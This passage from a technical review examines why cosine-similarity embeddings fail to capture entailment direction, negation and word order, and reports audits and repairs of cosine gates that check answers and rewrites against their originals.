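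The direction task uses only pairs in which one sentence entails the other but not vice versa. The program computes the similarity with each sentence as the premise and picks the order that scores higher. Cosine similarity is the same in both orders, so its accuracy is at chance. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the version of GaussCSE built on BERT-base, an early transformer language model.

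| Method | Entailment or not, average | Direction, SNLI | Direction, MNLI | Direction, SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE with cosine | 79.8 | guessing | guessing | guessing |
| GaussCSE, entailed pairs only | 69.4 | 64.8 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| with contradictions | 78.6 | 64.6 | 56.8 | 69.7 |
| with reversed pairs | 67.8 | 97.6 | 92.6 | 87.8 |
| with both | 78.9 | 97.4 | 91.9 | 86.2 |
| Longer sentence entails shorter | not applicable | 92.6 | 82.6 | 69.1 |

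The asymmetric formula achieved little by itself. After training on entailed pairs alone, GaussCSE got the direction right 62% of the time on average over the three datasets. Adding reversed pairs as negatives raised this to 92.7%, but didn't help with the ordinary task, whose benchmarks contain no reversed pairs. Adding contradictions instead raised the average on that task from 69.4% to 78.6%. With both kinds of negative, GaussCSE got the direction right 91.8% of the time with little loss on the ordinary task, where it came within a point of SimCSE's cosine.

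### How much of direction is length

A program can do well on the direction task by counting words. Yoda and colleagues tested the rule that the longer sentence entails the shorter one, and it was right for 92.6% of pairs on SNLI, because photo captions tend to be long and the crowdworkers' sentences short. Length is a real clue, since detail takes words, but it is unreliable. For example, "The nurse gave the patient morphine" entails "The nurse gave the patient a painkiller" but is one word shorter, so the rule gets this pair wrong.

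GaussCSE beats the length rule by only five points on SNLI but by almost 19 on SICK, where the rule scores 69.1%. The SICK result is much better evidence that the variances reflect meaning, especially because the model trained only on the other two datasets.

Other tests of direction need the same control. Huang and colleagues compared their trained source and target maps with several other methods but not with a word count, so length could explain some of the direction they found in Sentence-BERT's vectors.

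*The geometry of meaning* (Alsuhaibani, 2025) reports 90% accuracy on SNLI with a rule that needs no training and labels a pair as entailment if the premise's vector has a larger norm (length) than the hypothesis's. The rule used token vectors from BERT's seventh layer and represented each sentence by the one with the largest norm. When the average token vector was used instead, accuracy was 9%. Word count could explain both results, because a sentence with more words has more chances to contain a token vector with a very large norm, whereas averaging more vectors that point in different directions tends to give a smaller norm.

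Alsuhaibani didn't compare the rule with a word count. The paper presents the 90% as accuracy at separating entailments from all other pairs, but captions are usually longer than the hypotheses under all three labels. The figure makes more sense as accuracy on the entailed pairs alone.

Choosing a direction is also easier than checking an answer. If we already know that one of two sentences entails the other, we only have to find the more specific one, and a single number per sentence could be enough. A monitor can't rely on either sentence entailing the other, so it needs one score that accepts entailments and rejects converse errors, contradictions and unsupported additions. Yoda and colleagues tested direction and ordinary entailment separately, so their results don't show how well GaussCSE would make all these distinctions with one threshold.

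### Order embeddings

Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015), in *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, put direction into the geometry instead. Their vectors have no negative entries, and x entails y if x is at least as large as y in every coordinate. We can think of each coordinate as an amount of some kind of detail. The origin has no detail at all, so everything entails it. Trained vectors rarely obey the rule exactly, so the score is a penalty for breaking it:

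E(x, y) = ‖max(0, y − x)‖²

For each coordinate in which y is larger than x, the program squares the excess, and then it adds up the squares.

Suppose the morphine sentence is at (3, 2) and the painkiller sentence at (1, 2). The penalty for "morphine entails painkiller" is 0, because neither coordinate increases. In reverse, the first coordinate rises by 2, so the penalty is 4. If "The Danube flows through Vienna" is at (0, 4), the penalty is 4 from the morphine sentence to the Danube sentence and 9 in reverse, so neither entails the other.

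The two penalties for a pair always add up to the squared straight-line distance between the points. The morphine and painkiller sentences are 2 apart, and their penalties, 0 and 4, add up to 2². For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(x, y), so the cosine determines the sum of the two penalties but not how much belongs to each direction.

Order embeddings also avoid the crowding that conjunctions cause under a cosine gate. Taking the larger value in each coordinate combines the morphine and Danube sentences into (3, 4), which entails both with no penalty, however far apart the two original points are. Vendrov and colleagues found that, in their trained embeddings of images and captions, this operation roughly corresponds to combining concepts, and taking the smaller values roughly corresponds to abstraction.

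"Order-Embeddings of Images and Language" compares the same model trained with an order penalty and with cosine similarity. On SNLI, with neutral pairs and contradictions merged, the order penalty reached 88.6% accuracy and cosine similarity 79.3%. On WordNet, a database that records, for example, that every woman is a person, the order penalty reached 90.6% and cosine similarity 84.2%. The cosine model did worse there than a program with no learning, which only chained together the relations it already had and scored 88.2%.

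The order penalty can gain nine points on SNLI, even though the dataset contains no reversed pairs, because it doesn't require an entailed sentence to lie near its premise when the sentence is far vaguer. Cosine similarity does. Vendrov and colleagues saw this effect when they used captions to search for images. They tested the 100 pairs of captions for the same image that differed most in length. The correct image had an average rank of 6.4 among 1,000 with the order penalty, compared with 9.7 with cosine. For one short caption about a child with headphones at a laptop, the correct image ranked 24th with the order penalty and 286th with cosine.

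A model can get this gain without an order penalty. A neural network that took two sentence vectors from another model as input scored 87.7%. The choice of negative examples probably matters as well. Vendrov and colleagues' cosine model beat SimCSE's 75% on SNLI, although it was six years older and much simpler. They trained it to separate premises from both neutral sentences and contradictions, whereas SimCSE's hard negatives are all contradictions. Neutral sentences often add a plausible detail to the caption, and SimCSE's training does little to lower the scores of such sentences.

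### Boxes

Box embeddings represent entailment as containment. In two dimensions, a box is a rectangle, and the model outputs its centre and the width of each side. A specific text gets a small box inside the larger box of any text it entails. (GaussCSE has the opposite convention, with the wider distribution for the more specific sentence.) The score for "a entails b" is the share of a's box that lies inside b's:

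p(b | a) = volume(a ∩ b) / volume(a)

If a is a 2 by 1 rectangle inside a 4 by 3 rectangle b, then p(b | a) is 1 and p(a | b) is 2/12, or about 0.17. Both values come from Tversky's formula with weights of 1 and 0, applied to volumes instead of features.

*PROMPT2BOX* represents instructions for language models as boxes. "Write a romantic adventure story" entails "write a romantic story", because any response that satisfies the longer instruction also satisfies the shorter one. We can think of each instruction's box as the set of responses that satisfy it. The roughly 203,000 training examples include pairs from MNLI and instructions that GPT-4.1 rewrote into increasingly general forms. All the models trained on these examples, including the ordinary vector model, which learned to give entailed pairs a high cosine.

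The table compares them on three tests. In the retrieval test, the model receives an instruction and must find one from the same family with more constraints. In the triplet test, it must score an instruction's more general counterpart above an unrelated instruction or one in the wrong direction. The third test, in the last column, measures correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity.

| Model | Retrieval | Triplets | Human similarity |
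|---|---|---|---|
| Vector with cosine | 0.640 | 0.725 | 0.835 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.659 | 0.978 | 0.820 |
| Cosine times difference in vector length | 0.012 | 0.950 | 0.757 |
| Box | 0.738 | 0.868 | 0.760 |
| Box without linking examples | 0.775 | 0.924 | 0.661 |

Accuracy on triplets is a poor guide to accuracy in retrieval. The model that multiplies cosine by the difference in length gets 95% of triplets right but finds the right instruction only about 1% of the time. Retrieval ranks every instruction in the collection, and a large enough difference in length can probably place an unrelated instruction above the right one. A gate with a fixed threshold similarly needs scores that are comparable across all the pairs it will receive. For such a gate, the box model's lead over the hyperbolic model in retrieval matters more than its lower score on triplets.

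Both the geometry and the training data contributed to the box model's results. Trained without entailment data, the box model scored 0.687 on retrieval and the vector model scored 0.627. Adding the data raised the box model's score by about five points and the vector model's by one, presumably because cosine similarity can't represent the direction of entailment.

However, the box models agreed less closely with human similarity ratings. To limit this loss, the training data included 3,138 examples linking ordinary instructions to the rewritten ones. Removing these examples, which make up only 1.5% of the data, lowered the correlation with those ratings from 0.760 to 0.661 but improved both entailment scores. A developer who needs to measure both similarity and entailment may do better with two separate scores.

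Length is a possible shortcut here too. *PROMPT2BOX* compares box volume with prompt length as a predictor of how well language models respond, on the assumption that more specific prompts are harder. Volume reduced the error by 45% on one dataset and 18% on another, so it captures more than length. The retrieval comparison doesn't control for length, although adding constraints usually makes an instruction longer. Specificity is also somewhat vague as a target. Four people judged which of two instructions was more specific, or whether they were equally specific, and any two of them agreed only 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

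### Models without training in direction

GaussCSE, order embeddings and boxes were all trained on examples chosen to teach direction. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) looked for direction in three language models without such training. They left the models unchanged and used the vectors the models compute for nouns in context. For each of six relations, such as the one between "robin" and "bird", they trained a bilinear score, uᵀMv, and predicted the relation with the highest score. A seventh option covered unrelated words. None of the test nouns appeared in the training pairs.

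The directionality score is the share of word pairs for which the prediction is correct in the given order and changes to the reverse relation when the words are swapped, minus the share the same method achieves on random vectors. The highest score was 0.18, for the relation from a specific noun to a more general one in LLaMA-3.1-8B. No model scored above 0.07 for the relation between a part and its whole.

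A pair counts only if the method picks the right one of seven options twice, so these scores are not comparable with the 50% that guessing earns on a direction task. Scores never exceeded 0.02 even for synonymy, which is symmetric, so the vectors seem to reveal little about how two unfamiliar nouns are related, in either order. Larger scores in other work may partly reflect memorised words. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier test of BERT in which a classifier recognised more general terms with over 90% accuracy when one word of each pair had appeared in its training data, and under 60% when neither had. Their own results concern single nouns, and sentence vectors might contain more information about such relations.

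Taking the order of the two sentences into account doesn't guarantee good judgments either. *Plural Interpretive Biases* (Ren, 2025) compares cosines from two OpenAI embedding models with the entailment probabilities of BART and RoBERTa, two cross-encoders trained on MNLI. One experiment paired sentences like "The children knew each other" with "Every child knew every other child". In an earlier study, Dutch speakers more readily accepted this "every other" reading with verbs such as "know" than with "bite" or "kick".

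The larger embedding model reversed the human pattern, giving higher similarity for verbs like "bite", and RoBERTa reversed it too. The smaller embedding model hardly distinguished the verbs, and BART gave average probabilities between 0.78 and 0.90 for every type of verb. In another experiment, Ren used 40 sentences such as "The classes were small", which can describe each class or all of them together. The larger embedding model and RoBERTa both ranked these sentences very differently from how people ranked them.

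The test is limited because it compares English sentences with Dutch speakers' judgments of particular scenes, and because both cross-encoders are several years old. But it separates the two problems with cosine gates, since BART and RoBERTa can give different answers when the sentences are swapped, yet still misjudged what the verbs imply.

A symmetric score can't distinguish an entailment from its converse. Training an asymmetric score on reversed pairs can recover much of this distinction, at least for short sentences like those in the benchmarks, and adds little computation. GaussCSE stores two numbers per dimension instead of one, and the time to compute its KL divergence grows linearly with the number of dimensions, as it does for cosine. A developer could still embed every document in advance. But reversed pairs train a model only to identify which of two related sentences is more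 specific, and a monitor also has to detect when a single changed word makes an answer false.

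## Tests on texts that share wording but differ in meaning

A similarity score based on shared words will rate a reversed instruction as closer to the original than a faithful paraphrase if the reversal keeps more of the original words. For example, replacing "give" with "deny" in "The nurse must give the patient morphine before the operation" reverses the instruction but keeps seven of its eight distinct words. The paraphrase "Pre-surgical morphine is compulsory" has the same meaning but keeps only "morphine".

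Frias measured this difference in the texts he used to audit cosine gates. The average Jaccard word overlap with the original was about 0.72 for natural reversals and about 0.06 for faithful full rewrites. He argues that the gap comes from how language works, since a writer can negate a sentence by adding or swapping a word but has to find new words to restate it.

When a cosine gate accepts a reversal, the error comes from the embeddings or from how the cosine weighs their contents. As with contradiction in general, symmetry doesn't cause it.

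### Early results on negation and word order

Blagec, Xu and colleagues reported an early example in *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021, first published in 2019). They trained six embedding models on biomedical articles and compared the average cosine similarity of different kinds of sentence pair. Thirteen pairs in which one sentence negated the other averaged between 0.930 and 0.999, depending on the model. Eleven pairs that experts had rated highly similar averaged between 0.568 and 0.971, and their average was lower than that of the negated pairs in all six models. The researchers ran no significance test because the samples were so small.

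Word order causes similar trouble. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) presents a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs that share most of their words, only some of which are paraphrases. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but describe different trips. The best models trained on earlier datasets got fewer than 40% of the pairs right. Adding PAWS pairs to their training raised their accuracy to 85%, but models that couldn't relate distant words failed even then.

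More recent embedding models still give such pairs high cosines. Jina AI found a cosine of 0.9884 between "Flight from Berlin to Amsterdam" and "Flight from Amsterdam to Berlin" with its own model, jina-embeddings-v3. This insensitivity to word order within a text is a different problem from symmetry, which means that the score stays the same when the two texts are swapped.

A high cosine is hard to interpret by itself, because some models produce high cosines for almost any pair of texts. Jina AI fine-tuned an older model on about 11,000 examples of negation and changed word order, and the cosine between "He is standing by the table" and "He is standing far from the table" fell from 0.91 to 0.45. For "She ate dinner before watching the movie" and a version with the events in reverse order, it fell only from 0.98 to 0.93. The company doesn't report how the cosines for true paraphrases changed,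 so we can't tell how much of each drop came from distinguishing meanings better and how much from lower cosines in general.

### A test that separates wording from meaning

A test has to vary wording and meaning independently to show how each affects the cosine. Frias did this with a two-by-two design. Each original text has four variants, which either keep or reverse its decision and share either many or few of its words. The table shows how this would work for the morphine instruction, with word overlap in brackets.

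| | Same decision | Opposite decision |
|---|---|---|
| High overlap | The nurse must give the patient morphine before the surgery (0.78) | The nurse must deny the patient morphine before the operation (0.78) |
| Low overlap | Pre-surgical morphine is compulsory (0.09) | Pre-surgical morphine is forbidden (0.09) |

The test has two tasks. The first is to judge whether two hypotheses make the same claim, and the second is to judge whether a rewrite preserves a constraint. Each task has 10 original texts, with 10 pairs in each of the four cells, for 80 pairs in all. Frias matched the overlap without running any embedding model, so he couldn't have chosen pairs to suit a particular result. His first attempt, written by hand, failed its own check because opposite and agreeing texts in the same row differed too much in overlap.

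He tested seven embedding models in nine configurations, varying the prefix or vector length for some models. For wording, the AUROC is the chance that a high-overlap pair has a higher cosine than a low-overlap pair with the same kind of decision. Every configuration scored between 0.975 and 1.000 on both tasks. For the decision, the AUROC is the chance that a pair that agrees has a higher cosine than a pair that disagrees at the same level of overlap. These scores ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, with medians of 0.740 and 0.728 on the two tasks.

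The near-perfect wording scores depend partly on the wide gap between the two levels of overlap. When Frias split the pairs within each level into those with slightly more and slightly less overlap, the AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.93. The cosine therefore changes gradually with wording and can miss small differences.

The decision scores vary too much to support a single conclusion about embeddings. On high-overlap pairs alone, the models bge and mxbai separated reversals from paraphrases with AUROCs of 0.900 and 0.895 on the first task and 0.790 and 0.820 on the second. But the audited production system's configuration scored 0.535 and 0.440 across both levels of overlap, about as well as guessing. Restoring its vectors to full length gave 0.490 and 0.550, so shortening the vectors doesn't explain the failure.

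### How an ordinary test set inverts the result

Someone writing a test set by hand would probably use only two of the four cells. They would negate the original to get cases to reject and rephrase it to get cases to accept. This compares the top right of the table with the bottom left, so every bad rewrite shares more words with the original than every good one.

Frias simulated such a test set with his own pairs. In 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, the AUROC for separating faithful rewrites from reversals was exactly 0.000, meaning every reversal had a higher cosine than every faithful rewrite. In the other five, the AUROC was at most 0.040, so the faithful rewrite scored higher in at most 4 of the 100 comparisons.

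The AUROCs of zero arise because wording affects the cosine more than the decision does, and in this test set the two have opposite effects on it. The same configurations scored between 0.440 and 0.815 on the full design, so the zeros don't prove that the models can't represent negation or that they represent it backwards. Word overlap is a confounder, a variable that changes along with the thing being tested and can produce the result by itself. Blagec and colleagues' result has the same weakness, because their negated sentences were near-copies and their highly similar ones were not.

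Differences in word overlap misled Frias himself. In all 180 cases he compared, reversing a text moved its embedding less than restating it, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3, and for a time he treated this as a main result. But the reversals shared many more words with the originals than the restatements did. With overlap held constant, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

The ordinary, unbalanced test set makes the models seem less sensitive to meaning than they are, but it may predict a gate's performance well. A gate in use receives rewrites from people and language models, and if these follow the natural pattern, the bad ones will share more words with the original than the good ones. The balanced test set shows developers what information affects the cosine.

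A gate also needs a threshold, and no single threshold suits both levels of overlap. The best threshold differed between the two levels by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median difference of 0.264, and the cosine alone isn't enough to determine which level applies. Frias tested five thresholds, from 0.30 to 0.95, that he found in software or in vendors' advice. He measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good pairs accepted and the share of bad pairs rejected. Over 90 combinations of configuration, threshold and task, the median balanced accuracy was 0.525 and the best was 0.700, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

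### A guard that never fired

Frias also audited a guard from a production system. The guard compares an instruction with a later rewrite and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. He tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the original meaning and 15 that preserved it.

The guard flagged none of the 56 broken rewrites and none of the faithful ones. "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" and a version beginning "Administer the study drug" had a cosine of 0.9608. The lowest cosine for any broken rewrite was 0.832, so none came near the threshold.

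A better threshold would have helped very little. Even when Frias chose the threshold on the test data itself, balanced accuracy didn't exceed 0.58. The table shows the AUROC for four kinds of edit. A value below 0.5 means the broken rewrites tended to have higher cosines than the faithful ones. The held-out set was written in a separate session that included neither his texts nor his code.

| Edit | First set | Held-out set |
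|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Dropped constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Negation was one of the easier edits for this guard. Changing "must" to "should" or "5 mg" to "50 mg" replaces one word with another of the same kind, which may change the embedding even less than adding "not" does. The figures are rough because the first set has only 5 faithful rewrites for comparison and the held-out set has 10.

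Two of these edits would also pass an entailment check that ran only from the original to the rewrite. "The nurse must record the dose" entails "the nurse should record the dose", and an instruction with two requirements entails a version with one of them removed. To catch both edits, a guard would have to run the check in both directions.

LlamaIndex and LangChain, two widely used toolkits for building applications on language models, include the same kind of gate. LlamaIndex's gate grades answers by comparing them with a reference answer, and LangChain's removes redundant documents. Frias ran both on his own texts with their default thresholds, 0.8 for the grader and 0.95 for the filter. Depending on the embedding model, the grader accepted 42.5% to 85% of wrong answers, and the filter discarded the disagreeing document in 20% to 90% of cases.

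He thinks developers ship such gates because their tests never expose the problem. None of the four test suites he examined contained two texts with similar wording and opposite decisions. It is unclear how common these gates are. A keyword search turned up 36 candidates, and 9 of the 11 he read were real cosine gates.

### Repairs that failed on new texts

Frias tried two repairs. Before running them, he recorded his predictions and the score each would need. He also had results from an earlier trial of a third repair. The table gives their scores on the guard's two sets of rewrites. Chance is 0.5 throughout, and the NLI model's score is an AUROC.

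| Repair | First set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to mxbai, a stronger embedding model | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Combine the cosine with word overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use an NLI cross-encoder instead | 0.831 | 0.533 |

The mxbai model was one of the two best at recognising reversals when overlap was matched, but it did no better than guessing on rewrites with their natural overlap, because differences in wording outweighed the information it encoded about the decision.

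Frias had predicted that the second repair would work. It gives a small statistical model both the cosine and the word overlap, so that the model can learn to discount a high cosine when two texts share most of their words. In the first set, the faithful rewrites had overlaps between 0.11 and 0.50, mostly below those of the broken ones. In the held-out set, the faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79. The relation between wording and meaning changed with the author, so a correction that fitted the first set didn't fit the held-out set.

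The NLI model's failure is less conclusive. The 95% confidence interval for its held-out score runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so it could be worse than guessing or moderately useful. The model may also have been at a disadvantage because the texts are instructions, whereas the standard NLI datasets consist mostly of statements.

All of these results rest on little data. With 10 pairs per cell, most of the confidence intervals for the decision scores include chance, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure. One annotator labelled the pairs. One language model under one operator generated the texts, which are short software and clinical instructions. The held-out set was written in a separate session, not by an independent person. Frias tested only one deployed system from end to end. The mechanism is easy to check on any pair of sentences, but the failure rates could be quite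 different for other texts and systems.

### Larger tests of current models

Larger studies also find that current models handle some changes of meaning and miss others. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) took pairs of English sentences that people had rated for similarity and negated the first sentence of each pair by adding or removing a "not". Cao then tested whether eight popular embedding models placed a sentence closer to its partner or to its own negation. When people had rated the two sentences nearly equivalent, the partner was closer about 77% of the time. When they had rated them only roughly equivalent, the negation was closer slightly more than half the time.

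These models therefore treat a negated sentence much like a loose paraphrase. Cao also compared near-copies with paraphrases, but the models did far better on Cao's test than on Frias's unbalanced one. This is probably because many of Cao's paraphrases share much of the original's wording, so wording overlap is a weaker confounder.

Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, removed most of the overlap by comparing an English sentence and an altered version of it with a translation of the original into another language. In most languages, neither English sentence shares many words with the translation, so a model can't choose between them by counting shared words. To make the altered version, a program made one change to a formal representation of the original's meaning and generated English from the result. It negated a verb, swapped who did what to whom, replaced a word with its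 opposite, or replaced a word with a more general one, such as "penguin" with "bird".

Across 14 embedding models and more than 275 languages, negation was consistently the easiest change to detect. The other three changes were harder and about equally difficult, and no model got everything right. Accuracy also fell as texts grew longer, even though only one sentence had changed. It was about 15% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences on one dataset and 16% lower on another. This matters for gates that compare whole answers or documents, where a single false sentence is a small part of the text.

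The ALEE scores may overstate the models' ability, because regenerating a sentence can alter more than the intended detail. In one example, the program turned a sentence about tidal forces between galaxies into nonsense about a team darkening the galaxy's dark matter. A model could reject that version without detecting who did what to whom.

Wording still influences the similarity scores of larger models. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested embedding models with 8 and 12 billion parameters on groups of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reused the original's words with a different meaning. The models almost always succeeded when the distractor named a different person or thing. They did much worse when only an attribute (such as a colour) or a relation (such as which object was on the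 left) changed. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that training rewards a model for using whatever difference is easiest to detect, and that a changed name is usually enough.

The results also depend heavily on the encoder and the texts. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares the similarity scores of negated sentences with those of trivially altered sentences. In the best case it describes, the two distributions of scores overlapped by about 2%, and in one of the worst by 98%. The method separated the two groups less well as sentences grew longer.

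### Negation that the score ignores

If a cosine score does not reflect a "not" in the text, the embedding may lack information about the negation, or it may contain that information without it affecting the score. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined these two possibilities for models that embed images and captions in the same space. They mainly used CLIP, which ranks images by the similarity between each image's vector and the vector of a text query.

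Given the query "a dog", CLIP scored a photo with a dog above a photo without one 88% of the time, but "no dog" produced almost the same ranking. Over many kinds of object, the rank correlation between queries with and without "no" was 0.94. Identical rankings would give 1, and a correct response to "no" would give a strongly negative value. Changing "and" to "or" had about as little effect as trivial rewording.

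Alshehri and colleagues split each query's vector into two parts to find out why. The concept part is the closest match to the query that can be made by adding multiples of the vectors for the objects it mentions. For "no umbrella", this is some multiple of the vector for "an umbrella". The remainder is whatever is left over, and it stands at a right angle to the concept part. The similarity between query and image is the sum of the two parts' contributions:

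score = image · concept part + image · remainder

Any effect of "no", "and" or "or" beyond adding up evidence for the objects must come from the remainder. Suppose the query "no umbrella" has a length of 0.95 along the umbrella direction and a remainder of length 0.31. A photo with an umbrella has 0.28 along the umbrella direction and −0.02 along the remainder, and a photo without one has 0.20 and 0.01. The first photo scores 0.95 × 0.28 − 0.31 × 0.02 = 0.26, and the second scores 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.31 × 0.01 = 0.19. The remainder raises the correct photo's score relative to the other's, but the concept part lowers it by more.

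In this example, multiplying the remainder by 10 changes the scores to 0.20 and 0.22, so the correct photo wins. Alshehri and colleagues did the same with CLIP's real vectors. For "no" queries, the chance that a photo without the object outscored one with it rose from 12% to about 66%. The difference between the vectors for "not X" and "X" also pointed in a similar direction for different objects, and that difference alone ranked images correctly 70% of the time, so the vectors do contain information about negation, though it is weak.

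For "neither A nor B", amplifying the remainder didn't help. Ranking by the remainder alone was right only 17% of the time, because it mostly reflected how prominent the objects were. Here the vector itself points the wrong way, and reweighting its two parts can't correct the ranking without reversing one of them.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* applies the logic outside the similarity score. A language model first splits the query into objects and logical words. CLIP scores each object separately, and a formula converts each score into an estimated probability p that the object is present. If the query rules the object out, the program uses 1 − p. With the formula's settings for CLIP, the umbrella photo's score of 0.28 becomes a probability of 0.86, and the other photo's 0.20 becomes 0.35. For "no umbrella", the umbrella photo therefore scores 0.14 and the other photo 0.65. For "and", the program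 combines the values with an average that leans towards the smallest, and for "or" with one that leans towards the largest. It then uses the result to adjust CLIP's original score, so queries without logical words keep their original ranking.

On a benchmark of such queries, the method raised CLIP's accuracy from 58.3% to 85.5%. The best model that other researchers had fine-tuned to handle negation reached 73.2%. Accuracy on ordinary image search changed by no more than 0.1 percentage points. The method still depends on recognising the objects, and accuracy fell to 76% when CLIP was bad at detecting one of them. The main tests cover only one or two objects at a time.

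A text gate can't adopt this method directly, because its evidence is text rather than photos. Nothing in a photo without an umbrella resembles one, but a document that says "there was no umbrella" contains the word, and its embedding will probably be close to that of "an umbrella". The program would therefore have to work out what the document denies as well as what the answer denies, which is much of what an entailment model does.

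### The vector or the comparison

Both studies suggest that the comparison causes part of the failure. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, a signal for negation exists but the concepts outweigh it. In Frias's tests, the best models distinguish reversals from paraphrases until differences in wording overwhelm the distinction. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, describe the general problem. Suppose that each embedding consists of a part c, which contains what we want to measure, and a part z, which contains everything else, such as topic and style. Then

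cos(e₁, e₂) = (c₁ · c₂ + z₁ · z₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

and if z is much longer than c, the cosine mostly measures z.

For example, suppose a sentence has the vector (0.96, 0.28) and its negation has (0.96, −0.28), where the first number stands for topic and the second for polarity, meaning whether the sentence affirms or denies. A classifier that uses only the sign of the second number can tell them apart. But their cosine is 0.84, because polarity makes up only 8% of each vector's squared length. Tripling the second number in both vectors lowers the cosine to 0.13.

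Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, measured this effect for sentiment (whether a review is favourable or unfavourable). A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the embeddings, identified the sentiment of film reviews with up to 91.3% accuracy. Yet in all eleven models, the average cosine between reviews with the same sentiment was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher than between reviews with opposite sentiments. In the four models for which the paper reports it, the direction separating favourable from unfavourable reviews accounted for 2.4% to 6.7% of the variation among embeddings.

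A small average gap doesn't prove that a score ranks texts badly. He found gaps of only 0.02 to 0.08 even for topic, which embeddings capture well. The better evidence is that the model with the most accurate probe was still poor at retrieving reviews with matching sentiment. Sentiment is not the same as negation, but there is evidence that embeddings encode negation too. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) reports that 13 individual dimensions of BERT's embeddings respond strongly to it.

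If the information is in the vector, a developer can try changing the comparison instead of the embedding model. Cao did this by multiplying each number in an embedding by a weight before computing the cosine, with larger weights for dimensions that help place a sentence nearer its paraphrase than its negation. He tested this method on a harder benchmark, in which a model must choose the correct paraphrase from three candidates that combine negations with opposites. Eight models averaged 59% without weights and 74% with weights learned from 200 examples. The weighted cosine is still symmetric, so this is direct evidence that a symmetric score can become better at negation.

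But weights that Cao learned from simple negations raised accuracy on the harder benchmark by only about two points, so most of the 15-point gain came from learning that benchmark's particular kind of negation. Frias's combined gate similarly failed on texts by a different author, and Cao's weights might too.

The other approach is to retrain the model so that negation has more effect on the vector. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* describes HedgeMPNet, a version of the MPNet model retrained to place a sentence far from its negation. Retraining lowered the cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" from 0.81 to 0.39, and raised the cosine between "Global warming is real" and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" from 0.78 to 0.85.

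One of its tests, NevIR, uses two documents that differ by a negation and two search queries, each matching a different document. A model has to rank the documents correctly for both queries, and guessing succeeds 25% of the time. MPNet scored only 8%, because a model that ignores negation tends to put the same document first for both queries. HedgeMPNet scored 41%. A general language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored 74% with no special training when it read both documents and the query together.

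Despite this improvement, HedgeMPNet's score on ordinary retrieval fell from 43.1 to 35.8, and it agreed slightly less well with human similarity ratings. Its training also treats hedged sentences as matches for their unhedged versions, so "I will probably go to school" should be close to "I will go to school". This is reasonable for search, but it could make a guard even less likely to detect a change from "must" to "should", the edit that Frias's guard handled worst.

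Fine-tuning has not fixed negation in image search. Alshehri and colleagues tested CLIP and five fine-tuned variants on "no X" queries, and all six scored images without the object above images with it less than 20% of the time. They conclude that fine-tuning targets the wrong part of the system. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) argues that a single text embedding is structurally unable to reject a concept.

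The structural argument is too strong for a simple negation. If a model gave "no umbrella" exactly the opposite vector to "an umbrella", the same comparison would flip the sign of every image's score and reverse the ranking. The argument works better for "a dog and no umbrella". A single vector can add evidence for a dog and subtract evidence for an umbrella, but a photo with a very prominent dog could still outrank others despite containing an umbrella. Excluding every photo with an umbrella requires something other than a sum.

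So the fault can be placed in the vector or in the comparison, and a developer can work on either. The distinction matters most when the vector contains too little information for a better comparison to recover. The encoder in Frias's production system performed at chance on the decision even with overlap held constant. A probe trained on its vectors might have found information that the cosine missed, but he didn't train one. For strong encoders, the evidence suggests that the fault lies more in the comparison, but the lightweight corrections tried so far work best on texts like those used to fit them.

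## Causal direction in classifiers, benchmarks and hidden states

News reports often mention heavy rain and floods together, so a model trained on them will probably give "Heavy rain fell all night" and "The river burst its banks" similar embeddings. Their cosine similarity reflects the shared subject and is the same whichever sentence comes first. A gate based only on this score that accepts the rain as the cause of the flood must also accept the flood as the cause of the rain.

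*Predicting Directionality in Causal Relations in Text* (Hosseini, Broniatowski and Diab, 2021) gives the example that a cow can produce milk, but milk can't produce a cow. A program given only the two words can't label the pair correctly, because the right label depends on which word is supposed to be the cause.

A program may also receive the whole claim as a single text. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is true and "Lung cancer causes smoking" is false, although they contain the same words. The program would probably struggle to tell them apart because of the same insensitivity to word order that Jina AI's model showed with the flights between Berlin and Amsterdam.

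### Separate vectors for causes and effects

Researchers gave causes and effects different vectors several years before sentence embeddings became common. *Creating Causal Embeddings for Question Answering with Minimal Supervision* (Sharp, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2016) used 13 grammatical patterns, such as "CAUSE led to EFFECT", to extract 815,233 cause-effect pairs from news articles and Simple English Wikipedia. About 44% of a sample of 250 pairs contained some irrelevant material.

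One method pairs each content word in a cause with each content word in its effect and trains a version of word2vec on the pairs. This gives each word one vector as a cause and another as an effect, which amounts to having source and target maps for single words. To score "dancing causes happiness", a program compares the cause vector of "dancing" with the effect vector of "happiness".

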